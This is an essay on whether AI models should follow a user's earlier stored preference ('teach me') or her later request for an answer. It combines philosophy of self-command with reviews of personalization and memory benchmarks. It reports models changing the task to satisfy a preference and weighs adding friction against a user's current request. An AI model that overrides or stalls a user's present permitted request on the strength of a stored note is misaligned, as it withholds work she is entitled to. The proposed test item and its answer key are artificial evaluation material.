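The economist Thomas Schelling showed that in many cases nobody has to choose between a person's earlier and later wishes, because the two don't conflict. *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command* (Schelling, 1982) compares two hotel guests who both know they will want to watch a late film. One makes sure the room has a television so that the later wish will be satisfied, while the other asks for a room without one so that it will be frustrated. Only the second guest has a conflict, since the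 first simply likes different things at different hours.

If someone had described the November deadline to the student in September, she would surely have wanted to be given the formula at that point. Her wish to be taught didn't cover that request, so the assistant can give her the formula without choosing between her earlier and later wishes. But if in September she foresaw her Tuesday evening request, she probably hoped someone would talk her out of it.

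Harry Frankfurt's 1971 paper on free will helps describe what is wrong on Tuesday. People can want to have certain desires, and they can also want a particular desire to be the one that moves them to act, which Frankfurt calls a second-order volition. A handout from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019) gives the example "I want to want to concentrate on my work". Frankfurt's best-known case is the unwilling addict, who wants the drug, also wants not to take it, and wants to act on the second desire. Pomona College's notes on the paper quote Frankfurt's view that someone feels the lack of free will in the "discrepancy between his will and his second-order volitions".

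A student who asks for the answer while wishing she weren't someone who would ask is in a mild version of the addict's position. When she asks for a formula at work, she isn't in that position, because she is content to want it. Frankfurt's test concerns what she wants to want now, so her September statement matters only as imperfect evidence of that. Many pupils tick "explain the concepts" because it is the respectable choice, and they can want to want to learn for the same reason.

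Elster proposed a different test, which Schelling reports in a footnote. Typically one self plans ahead and makes arrangements to restrain the other, while the other thinks only of the current episode. Elster takes this asymmetry as a basis for deciding which self is authentic. By that test, the student's authentic self is the one who set up an obstacle in September, rather than the one who just wants Tuesday's exercise to be over.

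Schelling isn't convinced that anyone needs to decide which self is authentic. Both may be, and then the problem is how to be fair to two selves with opposite needs. Schelling also doubts that whoever judges between them is impartial. People write about the question only when they are awake, which may be why the self who set the alarm seems obviously right and the one who refuses to get up seems wrong. Teachers, economists and readers of a reference work may favor the earlier "teach me" for a similar reason, since they aren't stuck on an exercise at ten at night when they consider the question.

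### What the later student knows

The strongest reason to honour the later request is that the student may have learned something since September. She has now done forty exercises and knows how long they take. She may also have heard that the exam comes with a formula sheet, or found that she learns more from a worked solution, as people did from the finished cover letters. A rule that always favoured the planner would then hold her to an earlier, less informed opinion.

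Schelling raises the same worry about binding vows. Someone who arranged to pay a penalty for smoking might later learn that he is terminally ill and may as well smoke, and it is hard to design an exemption for him that an ordinary relapsing smoker can't also use. People may also face unforeseen emergencies. American law, as Schelling describes it, avoids the difficulty by not enforcing promises people make to themselves. The person who receives a promise can release the one who made it, so if a student makes a promise to herself, she can release herself whenever she likes.

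*Binding the Self* (Franklin-Hall, 2023) considers when an earlier will can outrank a later one in Ulysses contracts, in which someone asks another person to hold her to her present intentions and ignore any later attempt to cancel. It argues that she has the authority to make such a contract only insofar as her earlier will expresses the values she still holds at the later time better than her later will does. The earlier will gains no authority from coming first. The student's September wish to learn may therefore outrank her Tuesday request, but only if she still cares about understanding statistics on Tuesday.

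*Persons, Authority, and Advance Directives* (2026) goes further in the much graver case of instructions people write for a time when they may have dementia. It argues that self-government depends on psychological unity, so an instruction from a self with little connection to the present one carries minimal weight as an exercise of autonomy. Two months don't separate the student from her September self in that way, but a preference she saved at fifteen would begin to raise the problem if it still shaped her conversations at twenty-five.

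Even if she still holds the same values, it might be better for everyone if the assistant had a simple rule of following the latest request. People usually know more about their own situation than an assistant does, and an assistant that overrules them will sometimes do so because it has misread a single line in its memory. Some philosophers defend the right to withdraw consent on similar grounds. They argue that people's interests are best served by a rule that past consent can't override present refusal, even if the rule goes wrong in some cases.

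That argument seems decisive against refusing her outright. It is much less persuasive against the single reminder that OpenAI's rules allow, because she would still make the decision.

Her reasons can then help the assistant decide which request to follow. If she says "The exam has a formula sheet", that is new information, and she might never have asked to be taught the formula if she had known it in September. She asked for help resisting shortcuts because she expected hard exercises to be tedious, so "This is taking forever" is not new information. When Schelling imagines contracts that people can't cancel, he includes an inspection to find out "what it is that I am screaming about". An assistant can do a small version of that by asking whether something has changed. The student can lie, but she will at least have thought about her reasons.

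Asking the student afterwards wouldn't settle the question conclusively, even if she were grateful. Schelling shows why with a scene from a film of *Moby Dick*, in which sailors hold Captain Ahab down while the ship's blacksmith burns the stump of his leg to save his life. Ahab later bears them no grudge. Schelling first took this as proof that they did right, but then noticed that the man who gives thanks is no longer in pain, just as the man who agrees in advance is not yet in pain. Similarly, a student who passes her exam may be glad that the assistant nagged her in November, but by then she no longer has to put up with it.

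Whether she chooses to keep the obstacle would be better evidence. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms watch how many people voluntarily add breaks to their feeds. Similarly, if students could choose a delay before seeing solutions, and kept it on for a whole term despite experiencing its drawbacks, that would be stronger evidence than a statement in September or a grateful message in January.

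### Does "just answer" deserve the same protection?

Suppose the student had instead saved the preference "just answer, don't teach me", and on Tuesday evening she asks the assistant to help her work the exercise out. If earlier wishes deserve protection simply because they came first, the assistant should remind her that she had asked for answers only. That seems wrong, and the present-bias model shows why. If the effort is 6, she wants to learn on the night only if she expects a later benefit above 12, because she counts that benefit at half. When she planned ahead, any benefit above 6 was enough. A benefit large enough to make her choose learning on the night would therefore also have been large enough in advance. Her bias pushes her towards the answer, so a request to learn is more credible than a request for the answer.

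The protection should cover any plan that a person's own impatience threatens, including a plan to get answers. Schelling lists being caught in a mathematical puzzle among the ways people lose command of themselves. Suppose the student has a report due in the morning and tells the assistant, "only give me formulas tonight, and don't let me get drawn into why they work". At midnight she becomes curious about why statisticians divide by one less than the number of values. Say the digression would bring her 6 units of pleasure now and 10 units of displeasure tomorrow. At midnight she gives tomorrow's displeasure half weight, so the digression looks worth having, at 6 − 5 = 1. In advance she would have given both half weight and valued it at 0.5 × (6 − 10) = −2. These are the numbers of the original example with the signs reversed, so her "just answer" deserves the same reminder that her "teach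 me" did.

Elster (2003), in *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it*, discusses the traditional view that precommitment is a calm decision that forestalls later heated ones. Most stored preferences for answers probably don't come about that way. Someone who types "stop asking me questions and just answer" into her custom instructions after an irritating evening is instead letting a heated decision govern her later calm ones. Schelling calls this the danger that "the wrong self gets the jump".

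The two mistakes also differ in how easily she can undo them. If the assistant starts to teach her when she wants the answer, she can say so and lose a minute. Once she has seen 2.24, she can no longer find it unaided. This favours a brief check before revealing the solution to an exercise, but not at work, where she may be unable to make up the lost minute.

### A commitment, a remark and a parent's rule

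Read plainly, the student's September request, "teach me, don't just give me the answer", is an instruction about the exercise in front of her, although so far it has been treated as an attempt to bind herself. She doesn't predict that she will later want the opposite or ask the assistant to resist her when she does. She would be doing both if she wrote "don't give me solutions to my statistics homework this term, even if I ask". Someone who writes that has foreseen the conflict and, like the guest who wants a room without a television, has said which request she wants followed.

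A commitment of this kind justifies some friction, because she asked for it and can judge whether it is worthwhile, but a passing remark doesn't. If she mentions that she "should really understand this stuff" and the assistant saves "wants to be taught", she hasn't made the kind of arrangement that Elster's test requires. The assistant may reasonably use the note to help interpret an ambiguous request, but making it harder for her to override the note would enforce a promise she never made. If the assistant isn't sure whether she is making a commitment, it can ask her at the time whether she wants to be held to what she said.

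When a father schedules study mode for his daughter, he is binding her rather than helping her bind herself, so arguments about which of her selves to trust can't support him. His justification is that she is young and he is responsible for her. *Cognitive Delegation in Childhood* (Wei and Zhou, 2026) puts this justification in economic terms by modeling a present-biased child who can use AI to produce schoolwork without doing the thinking behind it. A summary of the research, *Economics of Skill Formation under Generative AI*, concludes that AI raises a child's welfare when what it calls governance is strong enough and lowers it otherwise, and that more governance is needed as AI becomes more capable. This supports adults who set limits, but it is again a theoretical result. It also gives an assistant no reason to tell the daughter that she is only being held to what she wanted.

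Some commitments that look voluntary were required by someone else. The objection to binding vows that appeals most to Schelling is that employers, judges and even school admissions officers would begin to demand them. A lecturer could easily require every student to save "teach me, never give me answers" and send in a screenshot. To the assistant, that instruction would look exactly like a commitment the student had chosen, because it is written in the first person and saved in a setting only she can edit.

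## Does a preference stated for one task hold for the next?

In November the student still wants to be taught, but that preference doesn't suit her request for a spreadsheet formula. A stored preference is valid if it is still true of the user, and applicable if it should shape the reply to the present request. An assistant that checks only validity will apply "prefers to be taught" at work as readily as at home.

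Checking the topic won't help the assistant much. A taste for spicy food is plainly irrelevant to a question about car tyres, but the student's wish and the formula both concern statistics. The person, the wish and the subject are the same as in September, but her reason for needing the answer has changed.

### One request in two situations

In September 2026, Lu and colleagues published PairPref, the benchmark that isolates whether a preference applies to a request. Each item keeps the preference and the request fixed and changes only the circumstances. In one item, a user who likes food hot enough to numb the mouth asks what to order at a noodle place. The user is eating alone in one version and, in the other, sharing the bowl with a companion who has been hiccuping after trying the table sauce. Extra chillies suit the meal only when the user is eating alone. The text doesn't tell the model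 to set the preference aside, so the model has to infer this from the hiccups.

A language model wrote the items based on 45 preferences, and the researchers filtered them with fixed rules and two other models. That left 1,227 pairs, 136 of which depend on a time constraint, as the student's request does.

Eight models then answered each situation in a separate call. They received the preference in a list of 16 memories and were told to use memories when relevant. In the multiple-choice version, a model picked one of four replies. One followed the preference, one departed from it and said so, one departed from it without comment, and one dealt with an unrelated task. In the other version, the model wrote its own reply, and a separate model judged whether the reply relied on the preference and whether it suited the circumstances.

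Lu and colleagues counted a pair of situations as right only if the model got both right. A model that follows every stored preference gets half the situations right, as does one that ignores them all, but neither gets any pair right.

| Model | Picked a suitable reply in both situations | Used the preference in both written replies | Wrote a suitable reply in both situations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.4% | 88.7% | 9.3% |
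| Kimi K3 | 59.5% | 83.6% | 10.6% |
| GLM-5.3 | 58.4% | 90.8% | 5.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.9% | 71.0% | 17.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.9% | 75.1% | 18.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 55.2% | 81.3% | 13.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 54.1% | 81.2% | 12.7% |
| Grok 4.6 | 23.6% | 92.0% | 3.6% |

When the models wrote their own replies, they used the preference in both situations in 71.0 to 92.0 percent of the scored pairs. They wrote suitable replies to both situations in only 3.6 to 18.3 percent of the pairs.

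The exact figures need some caution. The judge counted even implicit reliance on a preference as use, so a reply could fail for showing only a trace of it. Nobody compared the judge's verdicts on written replies with human verdicts. Two people checked a sample of 200 pairs and agreed with the intended labels for 180, but the researchers had first revised the situations in 107 of those pairs, and the models were tested on the unrevised versions. Some of the failures are therefore probably due to flaws in the benchmark, but a great many items would have to be flawed for correcting them to raise the 18 percent to a good score.

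### Why picking the right reply didn't help

One of the benchmark's users drinks only hand-poured, single-origin coffee and asks what to order at a market counter. Claude Opus 5 correctly picked the reply recommending a pour-over when the user's wristband held plenty of credit, and the one recommending ordinary drip coffee when the credit would cover only the self-serve urn. When it wrote its own replies, it again recommended a pour-over to the user with plenty of credit. With little credit, its reply began "Skip the urn" and suggested spending the credit on food and walking to another shop that would pour the coffee by hand.

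Some coffee lovers would welcome that advice, so the example is a less obvious failure than the judge's score of zero suggests. Still, the model satisfied a preference by changing the task. The equivalent in November would be to advise the student to understand variance first and finish her report tomorrow.

The coffee reply was typical. Among the pairs with usable written replies, Claude Opus 5 picked suitable replies to both situations in 719. When it wrote its own replies for those pairs, it still used the preference in both replies in 641 of them.

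Lu and colleagues suggest several explanations without testing them. The multiple-choice list includes a reply that drops the preference, so the model only has to recognise that reply as sensible, whereas a model writing from scratch has to think of dropping the preference. A model may also treat a stored preference as a requirement. It would then use any further reasoning to find a way to meet the preference, such as another coffee shop, without considering whether to meet it.

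Telling models that a preference can be true without being applicable helped a little. GPT-6 Astra's rate of suitable written pairs rose from 17.9 to 26.8 percent, though Kimi K3's fell slightly. In the multiple-choice version, seven of the eight models also became less likely to follow the preference when they should have under this stricter instruction.

### Are preferences turned up and down together?

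Six months before PairPref, *BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tested preferences about how an assistant writes. Each of ten invented users had five preferences, covering the assistant's role, style, tone, expressive markers such as emojis, and the user's nickname. The models wrote formal messages for these users to 39 recipients, including a bank loan officer and a court clerk. Bold type might suit a letter to a tax official, but jokes would not. Three annotators labelled which preferences belonged in which message, and the researchers kept only the cases on which all three agreed.

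The benchmark has two measures. The misapplication rate, which should be low, is the share of unsuitable preferences that appear in the message. The appropriate application rate, which should be high, is the share of suitable preferences that appear.

None of the ten models reliably applied the suitable preferences while leaving out the unsuitable ones. Gemini 3 Pro applied 88.7 percent of the suitable preferences but also 86.5 percent of the unsuitable ones. The much smaller Mistral 7B applied 49.8 and 38.5 percent, respectively. In one unsuitable case, a model described a client's rental history from the perspective of a comedian. All ten models could list every preference when asked, so forgetting doesn't explain the errors. Yoon and colleagues conclude that models raise or lower their use of all preferences together, instead of selecting the ones that fit.

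Their figures support only a weaker version of that conclusion. The four largest models all applied between 87 and 89 percent of the suitable preferences, but their misapplication rates ranged from 41 percent for GPT-5.2 to 86 percent for Gemini 3 Pro. If the two rates always rose and fell together, GPT-5.2 would also have applied fewer of the suitable preferences.

Adding an instruction to include appropriate preferences and suppress the others also worked far better here than the stricter wording did in PairPref. It cut Gemini 3 Pro's misapplication rate from 86.5 to 12.8 percent, while its appropriate application rate fell by less than four percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5's misapplication rate dropped from 53 to 14 percent, with a similar fall in appropriate application. The original instruction had told the models to consider the memories when composing a response, which may have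 encouraged them to use every one. Formal letters are also an easy case, because nearly everyone knows that a court clerk doesn't want emojis, while it's harder to work out which preferences apply to a shared bowl of noodles.

The student's case could resemble either test. "I need this for a report at three o'clock" shows the circumstances almost as plainly as a court clerk's name at the top of a letter. "Formula for the standard deviation of column B" gives the model no circumstances to reason from, so it is harder than anything in PairPref.

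### A decision that changes when a reply is due

*Over-Personalization Is a Decision Failure* (Jang, Jun and Lee, 2026) gives a more specific explanation for the gap between picking and writing. It splits the handling of a preference into three stages: knowing whether the preference applies, deciding whether to apply it, and writing a reply that matches the decision. It then uses BenchPreS and the benchmark on whether a preference should be ignored, support the answer or dominate it to look for the stage that fails. Most of the work was on four open models with 8 to 31 billion parameters, because researchers can inspect what happens inside them.

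The models did well when they only had to label each preference "apply" or "suppress". Gemma 4 31B correctly labelled 99 percent of the unsuitable preferences in BenchPreS. But when it had to write the message, it included those same preferences so heavily that its average leakage score was 9.44 on a scale from 1 to 10. The information had not been lost, because Jang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations and could still recover the right label while a model was preparing to write.

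In the next test, the models had to produce the labels and the message in a single call, and their labels got worse. Ministral 3 8B had recognised 84 percent of the unsuitable preferences when it only had to label them, but recognised 19 percent when it also had to write the message. In eleven of the twelve combinations of model and test set, the model more often made a wrong decision and followed it than made a correct decision and then wrote something else.

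To see what had moved, the researchers calculated a score for each decision,

s = log p(apply) − log p(suppress),

where p is the probability the model gives to each label. A positive score means that it leans towards applying the preference. Suppose that, when the model only has to decide, a suitable preference scores 3 and an unsuitable one −1. The model gets both right. Now tell it that it will have to write a reply afterwards. For Ministral 3 14B on BenchPreS, this announcement alone raised scores by about 2.4 on average. In the example, the suitable preference would rise to 5.4 and the unsuitable one to 1.4, so the probability of applying the unsuitable one would go from 27 to 80 percent. The two scores are as far apart as before, but both now fall on the "apply" side.

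Telling the models to finish with the fixed phrase "Task completed." didn't have this effect, so the second step alone wasn't the cause. In nearly every combination, the models' ability to rank suitable preferences above unsuitable ones changed by no more than the researchers' margin for noise.

If the fault is a shift, subtracting it should help, and it generally did. Having the model decide in one call and write the message in another also reduced leakage in all twelve combinations, compared with asking only for the message. Gemma's score on BenchPreS fell from 9.44 to 1.06. The gains were much smaller when the model had to gather the preferences from earlier conversation instead of reading them in a list.

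This fits the coffee example, since picking from a list is closer to a pure decision than writing is. It doesn't prove that Claude Opus 5 failed in the same way, because nobody outside Anthropic can read that model's activations, and PairPref's circumstances are subtler than a formal letter.

### Irrelevant memories and the cost of filtering them

A system could avoid the decision by withholding unsuitable memories from the model. Pulipaka and colleagues tested this. They first measured how badly irrelevant memories interfere by giving 18 models 200 cases in which a memory from one part of a user's life was irrelevant to a question about another. When one user asked for documentaries about deep-sea exploration, models brought up the user's fear of deep water, which came from a diving accident.

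The median failure rate was 53 percent when the researchers generated three replies to each case and counted the case as failed if any of them went wrong. For a single reply, the median was 28 percent. The researchers used a search procedure to find cases that made models fail, so neither figure is an estimate of how often a user would meet the problem in ordinary use. When they replaced the memories with ones chosen at random from other cases, failure rates fell to between a half and a twelfth of their original level. Newer models have since succeeded the ones tested, which included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5.

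The failure rate was highest, at 61 percent, when a memory about education was paired with a question about health. The memories in this category, "educational and formative experiences", are recollections such as bullying at school or a panic attack during a class presentation, and it is easy to see why a model might bring them into an answer about health. The result is not evidence that a person who prefers to be taught will get a quiz when asking about the dose of a medicine.

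Results on everyday questions are more reassuring. *PersonaMem-v3* (Jiang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) included general questions that needed no personalization. Its eight set-ups, built on four recent models, scored between 75 and 87 percent for leaving personal details out. If the student asks about a bus timetable, she will probably just get the times. The danger is greatest when the request and the preference share a subject, as they do at work in November.

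Pulipaka and colleagues tried two ways of filtering memories. The simpler filter turned each memory and request into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and passed on only the memories whose numbers were similar enough to the request's. As they raised the threshold from 0 to 60 percent similarity, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50 percent to 0, but failures to make full use of helpful memories rose from 20 to 97 percent. The other filter was a language model that chose which memories to pass on. With it, failures from irrelevant memories fell from 50 to 31 percent, and failures to make full use of helpful ones rose from 19 to 27 percent.

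The language model offers the better trade-off, but the harm from losing a few helpful memories depends on what they contain. A user whose memories are mostly about hobbies gets blander recommendations. If the assistant loses the student's "prefers to be taught" memory on a Tuesday evening, it solves her exercise for her.

A similarity filter is particularly unsuited to her preference. "Prefers to be taught" doesn't name a topic, so it resembles neither her request for a formula nor the five waiting times she pastes in that evening, and a strict threshold would drop it from both. If the note were "wants to be taught statistics", it would resemble both requests, and the filter would keep it for both. No threshold reliably separates her job from her homework, because both involve statistics.

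Lu and colleagues found the same obstacle. In 98.6 percent of their pairs of situations, a model that saw the circumstances judged the preference relevant to both. The same model judged the preference applicable in 87.9 percent of the situations that called for it and 25.2 percent of those that didn't. Filtering by applicability can therefore work much better than filtering by relevance, though it would still have let the preference through in about a quarter of the situations where it didn't belong.

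### Is "teach me" like a taste in coffee?

None of these benchmarks was designed to test a preference for being taught, so applying their results to the student requires an argument. PairPref covers food, films, activities, goods, routines and social life. Some users in BenchPreS want replies from the perspective of an elementary school teacher, but that preference concerns the assistant's persona and has nothing to do with whether the user learns. The educational memories in PersistBench are biographical.

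Models will probably confuse relevance with applicability here too, and the problem may be worse. The models in PairPref were given circumstances to go on, such as hiccups or a wristband low on credit, while a request for a formula often comes with none. Deciding whether the preference applies as a separate step from writing the reply should help for the same reason it helped Jang and colleagues' models, because it is easier to judge whether a user wants to work something out herself before a reply is under way.

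It is harder to predict how strongly a model will apply a stored preference for being taught. A taste in coffee or a fondness for emojis gives the model something to add to its reply, but "Prefers to be taught" requires it to leave out the answer, which assistants are already inclined to give. In the tests by Teo and colleagues, models stepped in far too early without any stored preference. If the stored preference has the stronger effect, the assistant will question the student at work; if the inclination to answer is stronger, it will give her 2.24 in the evening, even with her preference available to it. The benchmarks do count suitable preferences that models fail to apply, but they aren't designed to test a wish to have the answer held back. A good score on them is therefore little assurance that an assistant would withhold the 2.24 in the evening.

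Partial use of a preference also matters more here than in the dinner example, where the food is either too hot for the companion or it isn't. The assistant could give the student the formula at once and add a line of explanation. A judge following PairPref's rules could mark that reply as a failure because her preference influenced it, even though she got the formula and perhaps a little extra help.

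### A paired test for "teach me"

With some changes, PairPref's design could test the student's preference. Each test item would need one stored note, one request that sounds natural in two situations, and details in each situation that imply what she wants without stating it. Here is one such pair.

| | At home | At work |
|---|---|---|
| Stored note | Prefers to be taught rather than given the answer | The same |
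| Circumstances | She has a free evening and has reached question three of her problem sheet | She is filling the last empty cell of a report for a meeting in ten minutes |
| Request | "What's the standard deviation of 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10?" | The same |
| Suitable reply | A hint or question that leaves her to find the number | 2.24, straight away |
| Failure | 2.24 appears anywhere in the reply | She has to answer something before she gets 2.24 |

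The multiple-choice version would offer four replies: a question about how far each value lies from the mean, 2.24 with a note that the steps are being skipped because of the meeting, 2.24 alone, and advice on formatting the report. Comparing a model's choices with its written replies would show whether it can select the right kind of help and still fail to provide it.

The test should score written replies by what the student receives. At work, "2.24, and I can show you why later" should pass. At home, a reply that offers a hint and then prints the solution underneath should fail, because she can't unsee the solution. Lu and colleagues excluded replies that covered both possibilities, which made sense for restaurant orders. This test should keep them, because they are among the most likely replies and their effect differs between the two situations.

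It should also run every pair without the note. A model might give hints at home merely because she mentions a problem sheet, and then a correct pair would not show how it uses memory. If the model gives 2.24 in both places without the note and asks a question in both places with it, the note has changed its behaviour, but the model has shown no judgement about when to apply it. Another run should replace the note with "prefers quick answers", which a system might have inferred from her requests at work. If the model then solves homework for which it gave only a hint without a note, a preference from her job has spoiled her exercise, and this is the error she is least likely to notice.

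Some pairs should include unhurried work or urgent study. The student might have a free afternoon at the office and want to understand the figures in her own report, or her problem sheet might be due in ten minutes. Otherwise a model could pass by treating "meeting" as a signal to answer and "problem sheet" as a signal to teach. The pairs also need to cover many subjects besides statistics, because two hundred versions of the waiting-time exercise would mostly measure the same thing.

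The hardest part is deciding which reply is right. Three annotators can agree that a loan officer shouldn't receive emojis, but they can't know whether a student with ten minutes left on a problem sheet wants the mark or the practice. If researchers keep only unanimous cases, as Yoon and colleagues did, they will discard the cases where guidance is most needed. It would be better to collect real requests from students and ask each student, before showing a reply, which kind of help they want this time.

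## When does a stored preference go out of date, and can an assistant notice?

In November the student still preferred to be taught, but that preference didn't suit the task. By January her course is over and "prefers to be taught" no longer describes her, but she hasn't told the assistant. She has little reason to, because people ask to be taught when they want something from the next reply, and once they stop wanting it they have no request to make.

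A user's preference for learning or for getting the answer can go out of date in several ways. A student's course can end, or she can learn the skill, so that finding a standard deviation becomes a chore. If she asked for "just the answer" because she had ten minutes before a meeting, that preference is out of date once the meeting starts. She can also change her mind, perhaps because she has come to enjoy working things out or has given up on statistics.

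Someone could have written down the exam date in September. The deadline also has a set time, though it is only minutes away. The assistant can judge her skill in each topic from her work, if she does that work where the assistant can see it. She could change her mind at any time, and the first sign may be an irritated reply to a guiding question.

### Successful teaching changes the help she needs

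A preference for being taught can end, oddly, because it achieved its purpose. The user wanted to acquire the skill, and once she has, she is no longer a beginner.

*The expertise reversal effect* (Sweller, Ayres, Kalyuga and colleagues, 2003) reviews experiments on this problem, which show that techniques that work very well for inexperienced learners can lose their effect on more experienced ones, and can even do harm. The explanation is that working memory can hold only a few new things at once. A beginner has to keep track of the mean, the differences, the squaring and the division by four separately, and a worked solution saves her from hunting for the next step while she does so. Later she knows the whole procedure as one unit, which psychologists call a schema. She then learns nothing new from the same solution, but still has to read it and match it to what she knows. The Chartered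 College of Teaching's *Expertise Reversal Effect and its Instructional Implications* gives teachers the same warning about strong support for pupils who already know a lot.

The effect appears across many experiments. Learning & the Brain's *One Size Doesn't Fit All* summarises a meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier, Peters and Brod, who combined 176 results from 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners who knew little about a subject learned more with strong support, by about half a standard deviation, while those who knew a lot learned more with weak support.

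In this research, strong support often means a complete worked example. So when the student says "teach me" in the first week of the course, she might need to see a full solution to one exercise and then try the next one herself. By November, she might need to be left alone until she asks for help. An assistant that always responds to "prefers to be taught" with a guiding question could give too little help at the start of term and too much at the end.

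That seems to contradict the Singapore experiment, in which beginners did better when they started with the problem. But those beginners got full instruction afterwards, and their advantage was in understanding rather than calculation. Some of the disagreement probably arises because researchers measured different things. Some remains, and someone designing a tutor can still find good evidence for opening with either a problem or an example.

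Koedinger and Aleven's assistance dilemma, whether to give help or withhold it, covers both cases. LearnLab's *Assistance dilemma* describes it as central to the education wars between advocates of direct instruction and advocates of discovery, and says neither side is likely to be right. It proposes that researchers work out how much help is best for a given instructional goal and for what the student already knows relative to that goal.

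Koedinger and Aleven studied the dilemma in Cognitive Tutors, programs that follow a student through a problem and choose new problems based on how well she does. A chat assistant sees only the steps she types. Her stored preference was recorded once, in September, and covers her goal but not her knowledge. It can stay true all term while the right way to act on it changes with what she knows. By the middle of the term she may be quick at standard deviations and lost on confidence intervals, so a single level of help for "statistics" would be wrong for one of them.

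### A remark that makes an old memory untrue

Users sometimes mention something that implies a stored preference no longer holds. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI systems notice. In its main example, a user who enjoys cycling to work every day says months later that they broke a leg playing basketball. The later message doesn't mention cycling, but an assistant planning the user's commute should stop suggesting the bike.

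Chao and colleagues describe the user at time t by a hidden state,

S_t = {v_t(a) | a ∈ A},

where A is a set of attributes, such as health, location and commute, and v_t(a) is the value of attribute a at that time. The assistant never sees this state. Each message gives it partial evidence about a few of the values, and it has to keep revising its estimate of the rest. An implicit conflict occurs when a new message, combined with ordinary knowledge of the world, makes an old value untenable although no message has openly corrected it.

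Sometimes both messages concern the same attribute, as when a user who lived in Seattle sets up utilities for a new flat in Portland. In the cycling example, a change in one attribute (health) affects another (commute), which is harder to spot. The statistics student's case is similar. If she writes "the exam went fine, thanks", the assistant learns about the exam but has to infer what that implies about teaching.

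The benchmark contains 400 such conflicts. A language model wrote the pairs of messages, a second check rejected pairs that were too obvious, and human experts reviewed them. The researchers then placed each pair among unrelated conversations of up to 150,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read, and tested each system with three prompts. The first asked directly whether the old fact still held. The second assumed it did, such as a request for a maintenance plan "since the user rides a bike every day". The third was an ordinary request that the change should affect, such as a commute plan for the week.

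The table gives the scores for conflicts that carry over from one attribute to another. The last column gives the overall score for both kinds of conflict. LightMem was the best of five existing memory systems, and CUPMEM is the researchers' own prototype. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini.

| System | Asked directly | Old fact taken for granted | Ordinary request | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.0% | 14.0% | 55.0% | 55.2% |
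| Qwen3.5-27B | 42.0% | 3.5% | 23.0% | 31.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.0% | 2.0% | 17.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.5% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 8.7% |
| LightMem | 21.5% | 0.5% | 7.5% | 17.8% |
| CUPMEM | 89.0% | 75.0% | 43.0% | 68.0% |

Newer models have replaced all of these, so the pattern of errors matters more than the scores. Models that recognised a change didn't always act on it. Qwen3.5-27B answered 42 percent of the direct questions correctly but adapted to the change in only 23 percent of the ordinary requests. Nearly every system accepted an outdated assumption when the prompt contained one. The student is unlikely to include an outdated assumption about her own life, but a stored preference could have a similar effect, though STALE didn't test this directly. The model reads "prefers to be taught" as a given before her request, so in January the memory system would supply the false assumption.

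Existing memory systems helped very little. Four of the five scored below plain GPT-4o-mini, the model they were built on. Chao and colleagues examined LightMem to find out why. When it stored new evidence, the old memory it contradicted was among the three closest entries 60.5 percent of the time. But LightMem marked only 3.3 percent of those old memories for updating, so it usually kept both. On ordinary requests, it retrieved the new evidence about two thirds of the time, and when it did, it still failed 78.6 percent of the time. The student's file could likewise contain "prefers to be taught" and "passed her statistics exam in December" without the system linking them.

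When new information arrives, CUPMEM has a language model compare it with old memories that it might affect, including ones about other parts of the user's life. The model decides whether to keep, retire or replace each memory, or mark it as unresolved. This raised GPT-4o-mini's overall score from 8.7 to 68 percent. But on ordinary requests, CUPMEM scored lower than Gemini 3.1 Pro did without a memory system. Those requests are the most similar to the student's in January, which asks for a confidence interval and mentions nothing else.

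Her case is also less clear-cut than the ones in the benchmark. A user with a broken leg can't cycle for a while, but a student who has passed an exam may still want to learn. Every scenario in STALE contains a real conflict, so a system that retired memories too readily would lose few points. That system might drop this student's preference after she mentions passing a mid-term test. A system that deletes the cycling memory will also have to learn it again once the leg heals.

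### Storing a belief about the user

*HabitusMem* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores more about each preference. It describes the user in records with four parts: a claim, the evidence for it, its scope, and its status (active, superseded or retracted). The student's record might be "wants hints before solutions | evidence: her message of 12 September | scope: statistics course | status: active". This record includes most of the detail that "prefers to be taught" left out.

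The design follows a rule for updating beliefs about something that changes. Let z_t be the user's preferences at time t, o_t the latest message and b_t the assistant's belief. Then

b_t(z_t) ∝ p(o_t | z_t) ∫ p(z_t | z_{t−1}) b_{t−1}(z_{t−1}) dz_{t−1}.

The integral adjusts the previous belief for the chance that the user has changed since. The factor in front of it then gives more weight to the preferences that would best explain the new message. The earlier calculation with Bayes' rule included only this second step. HabitusMem doesn't compute these probabilities. It uses a small language model that the researchers trained to write the records, and the formula describes what the records should contain.

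HabitusMem also keeps the original conversations and writes its records only after a new request arrives, which avoids summarising a conversation too early. But long histories don't fit. In one of the two tests, the system kept the beginning of each history and cut the rest, including the most recent part, which matters most for telling whether a preference has ended.

That test was PersonaMem-v2, an earlier version of the benchmark described in the previous section, with 5,000 multiple-choice questions about users whose preferences sometimes change. A Qwen model answered 53.7 percent correctly with HabitusMem's records, 48.9 percent with the best rival memory system, and 44.6 percent with no memory. It answered 56.9 percent correctly when given the history itself. The ranking was the same with a DeepSeek model, but the scores were lower. On VitaBench 2.0, in which an assistant orders food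 or books travel to suit a user's past choices, HabitusMem had the highest average score of the memory systems with both models. But the assistant using it completed only about 13 percent of tasks in all four attempts.

The labels for evidence, scope and status contributed little to this. When the researchers trained a version that wrote plain bullet points, accuracy on PersonaMem-v2 fell by less than two percentage points. With Qwen on VitaBench, the plain version was more consistent, succeeding in all four attempts on 17 percent of tasks. Most of the gain in answering came from writing the records for each request, since accuracy with Qwen dropped to about 40 percent when the system couldn't see the request. Lu and colleagues also report that HabitusMem still makes mistakes with preferences that users have retracted. The student would be retracting hers if she wrote "you can stop teaching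 me now".

Marking a preference as superseded or retracted can't help much if the user writes nothing, because the system needs a later message to base the label on. If a student's course ends over the Christmas holidays and she sends no message, the record stays active.

### Averaging what she does

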